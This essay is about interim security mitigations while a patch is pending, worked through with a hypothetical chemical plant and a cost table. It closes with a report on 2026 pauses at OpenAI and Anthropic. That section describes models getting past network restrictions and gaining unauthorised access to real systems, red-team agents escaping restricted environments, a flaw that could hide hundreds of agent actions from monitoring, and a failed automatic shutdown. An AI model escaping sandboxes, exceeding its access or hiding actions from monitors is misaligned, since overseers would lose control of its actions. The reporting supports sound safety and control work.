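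Speed depends partly on who has the authority to decide. Goldman recommends giving someone that authority before an emergency. Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, reports a Symantec analysis of an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure in September. Detecting the attack took 19 minutes, beginning the response took 19 hours, and containing the attack took another nine hours.

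Some measures have to be in place before anyone knows about the flaw. Dick O'Brien of Symantec told the same conference that attackers first tried to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell 19 minutes after its disclosure, but Amazon detected an attempt four days before the disclosure. He recommends standing restrictions, such as allowing only approved programs to run and giving each AI agent as few permissions as possible. (Symantec and Miggo both sell security products.) Engineers can take their time verifying a standing restriction, whereas they have to check an emergency filter within hours.

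### What each measure can break

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a learned controller sets the heating and cooling of a reactor, and a monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. Researchers publish a flaw in the monitor's maintenance connection, which engineers use to load new detection rules. An attacker can switch off the checks by sending an overlong message over that connection. The supplier has a patch, but because the monitor can block commands, the patched version must be revalidated, which will take three weeks.

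The narrowest measure is a virtual patch, a filtering rule in front of the flawed program that drops the messages an attack needs. For example, the plant's firewall could drop every maintenance message longer than 200 bytes. The monitor's code stays the same and the firewall runs on its own hardware, so engineers have much less to recheck. But they could no longer load a legitimate rule file of 240 bytes. An attacker may also be able to get past the filter by splitting a long message into two short ones that the monitor rejoins. And a new filtering rule can itself cause an outage, as one of Cloudflare's did in 2019.

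Switching off the maintenance connection blocks this attack route completely. It also stops the plant from loading detection rules, so the monitor would be out of date if a different attack came during those three weeks. Other functions may depend on the connection too. For example, if the connection sets the monitor's clock, the clock will drift without it, and the monitor may start to reject commands because their timestamps look wrong.

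The plant could instead allow maintenance only from one laptop in the control room. This keeps the maintenance function available, but if the laptop breaks while the monitor is wrongly blocking a cooling command, nobody can correct the monitor. The restriction also doesn't stop an attacker who already controls the laptop.

Cutting the link to the office network keeps out attackers who have to come through it, but it also stops the monitor's alarms from reaching a security centre if they are sent over the same link. Staff who still need to move files may bring them in on USB sticks, which can carry malware.

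A person could approve the controller's commands, but the controller sends one every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. The plant would have to require approval only for unusual commands, such as temperature changes of more than five degrees. People also approve things they shouldn't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer.

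Running at reduced capability limits what a successful attacker can do. The plant might keep the reactor within a narrow temperature range and produce less. Engineers must have already validated that range, because at low flow a reactor may mix its contents poorly and develop hot spots. OpenAI did something similar after an earlier pause in its staff's use of a model. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it restored limited access under deliberately conservative controls and later adjusted them because they interrupted work unnecessarily.

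Stopping the reactor removes most of the danger from false commands. But shutting down and restarting have their own hazards, and both take the reactor through temperatures and pressures it rarely reaches in normal operation. If the attacker's aim was to halt production, a shutdown also achieves it.

Goldman recommends testing a mitigation against the known attack and its variants, and checking that legitimate use still works. In the plant, engineers would send the firewall the overlong message both whole and in pieces, then load every rule file they expect to need.

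### What industrial guidance allows

Under IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), part 2-3 of the IEC 62443 series, a plant's owner may delay a patch if installing it would cost more than the risk it removes, especially if other controls, such as disabling or removing features, reduce that risk. Most plants install patches during routine maintenance outages, which may come every quarter, every year or less often.

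IEC recommends that owners test each patch under realistic conditions and install it at the next opportunity the plant's design and operations allow. Its main recommendations to owners set no maximum delay, and an annex gives only sample timeframes, graded by severity. A mitigation may therefore replace a patch until the next outage, even if that is a year away. IEC also recommends updating the record of installed and available versions at least quarterly, which would be a sensible time to recheck each mitigation.

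The guidance starts when a patch becomes available. It does not cover the period between finding a flaw and creating its patch, and it refers readers to other parts of the series for general countermeasures. The Canadian edition, CSA Group's *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, has the same exclusion.

Control systems often run for decades, and suppliers stop supporting them long before owners replace them, so some equipment will never get a patch. IEC tells owners to consider other mitigations in that case. A Packt textbook on industrial security suggests blocking access to the vulnerable service with a firewall rule, or buying a better product. It adds that doing nothing is sometimes the right decision, depending on how critical the application is and on the details of the flaw.

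### Three weeks with a filter or a shutdown

Suppose the managers of the chemical plant are choosing between the firewall rule and a shutdown. The figures are invented. A successful attack would cost $30 million in damage and lost production. A shutdown costs $200,000 a day, plus $300,000 to restart. The firewall rule takes two days to write and test, and then stops 90% of attacks. It also has a 2% chance of blocking something essential, which would cost $5 million, so this risk adds $100,000 to the expected cost.

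The managers don't know how often an attack would succeed without any protection, so they try two rates, one attack every 200 days and one every 20 days. At the lower rate, two unprotected days and 19 filtered ones give

0.005 × 2 + 0.0005 × 19 = 0.0195

expected attacks or, by the same formula as before, a 1.9% chance of at least one. Multiplying by $30 million and adding the filter's own $100,000 gives about $0.7 million.

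| Choice for the 21 days | Expected cost at one attack per 200 days | Expected cost at one attack per 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $3.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Keep running and add the filter after two days | $0.7 million | $5.4 million |
| Shut down for two days, then run with the filter | $1.1 million | $3.5 million |
| Shut down throughout | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |

At the lower rate, the plant should keep running while engineers prepare the filter. Even doing nothing would cost less than a three-week shutdown. At the higher rate, the two unprotected days are too dangerous, so the best choice is to stop until the filter is ready.

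That result depends heavily on how well the filter works. At the higher rate, a full shutdown becomes the cheapest choice if the filter stops less than about 86% of attacks. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need to see the filter block about 22 independent variants without a miss before they could claim 86% with reasonable confidence. Real attackers will choose whichever variant gets through, so the managers should want a wider margin.

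The calculation also leaves out injuries. If a false command could release toxic gas over a town, the plant should shut down unless its owners can show that some independent protection, such as a pressure relief valve, would prevent the release.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own AI work in 2026 while they improved the safeguards around it. After a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI then restored a more limited way of running code and assessed workloads one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

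For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept the largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. The company reported significant costs and delays, and it prioritized moving safety research to the secured environments.

The new safeguards included a monitor, and OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

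On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The other runs presumably relied on the same assumption, so stopping only the first would have let the others continue without a valid argument for their safety.

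Stopping the run took longer than OpenAI had planned because an automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. A plan that relies on an emergency stop therefore needs to include tests of the stop itself. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

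OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more simulated attacks. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's October account of what followed. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI counts the 11 days from 20 September, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

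The restarted training has no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evidence that the safeguards now work comes mainly from OpenAI. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

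Anthropic's pause was narrower. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests of their hacking abilities. It suspended outside tests of this kind on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape from a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Both kinds of test had resumed by 31 August. Outside testers now have to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it continuously.

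Pausing these tests had a drawback, because developers use them to learn what a new model can do. That drawback is tolerable if developers also delay the model's release.

Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most were running again by the end of August, but some remained paused pending an updated classifier. As at the plant, part of the controlled system was stopped until an update to its monitor was ready. The classifier for training needed a special design because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it might learn to evade the monitor.

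### When temporary measures become permanent

The main objection to interim mitigations is that they tend to become permanent. Once the filter is working, the patch seems less urgent, and the next outage is already booked for other work. Goldman's measure of the time until the risk falls could make this worse. It stops counting as soon as a team validates the filter, so managers who track only that measure would think the problem was solved.

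The remaining risk accumulates over time. At the plant's lower attack rate, the chance of a successful attack through the filter is about 1% over the 19 filtered days, but 17% over a full year. The expected harm from such attacks over a year is about $5 million, more than the three-week shutdown would have cost. The filter may also become less effective as attackers find new variants and engineers change the messages it was written for.

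Goldman replies that a mitigation is meant to protect the system only until the patch is installed, and that organisations should keep tracking the time to the permanent repair. Each mitigation therefore needs an owner, a date for retesting and a planned outage for the patch. On the retest date, the owner should have to renew or replace a mitigation such as a filter, because letting it expire automatically would leave the plant exposed. If no patch will ever exist, the owner should stop calling the mitigation temporary and verify it as thoroughly as any other permanent part of the plant.

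Managers are more likely to end expensive measures too soon. Every day of a shutdown costs the plant $200,000, and a pause in training delays a developer's next model. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. More simulated attacks before the restart might have revealed the remaining gap, though a longer first pause might not have. Managers should therefore decide before a shutdown begins what evidence would justify ending it, because they are under less pressure to restart then.
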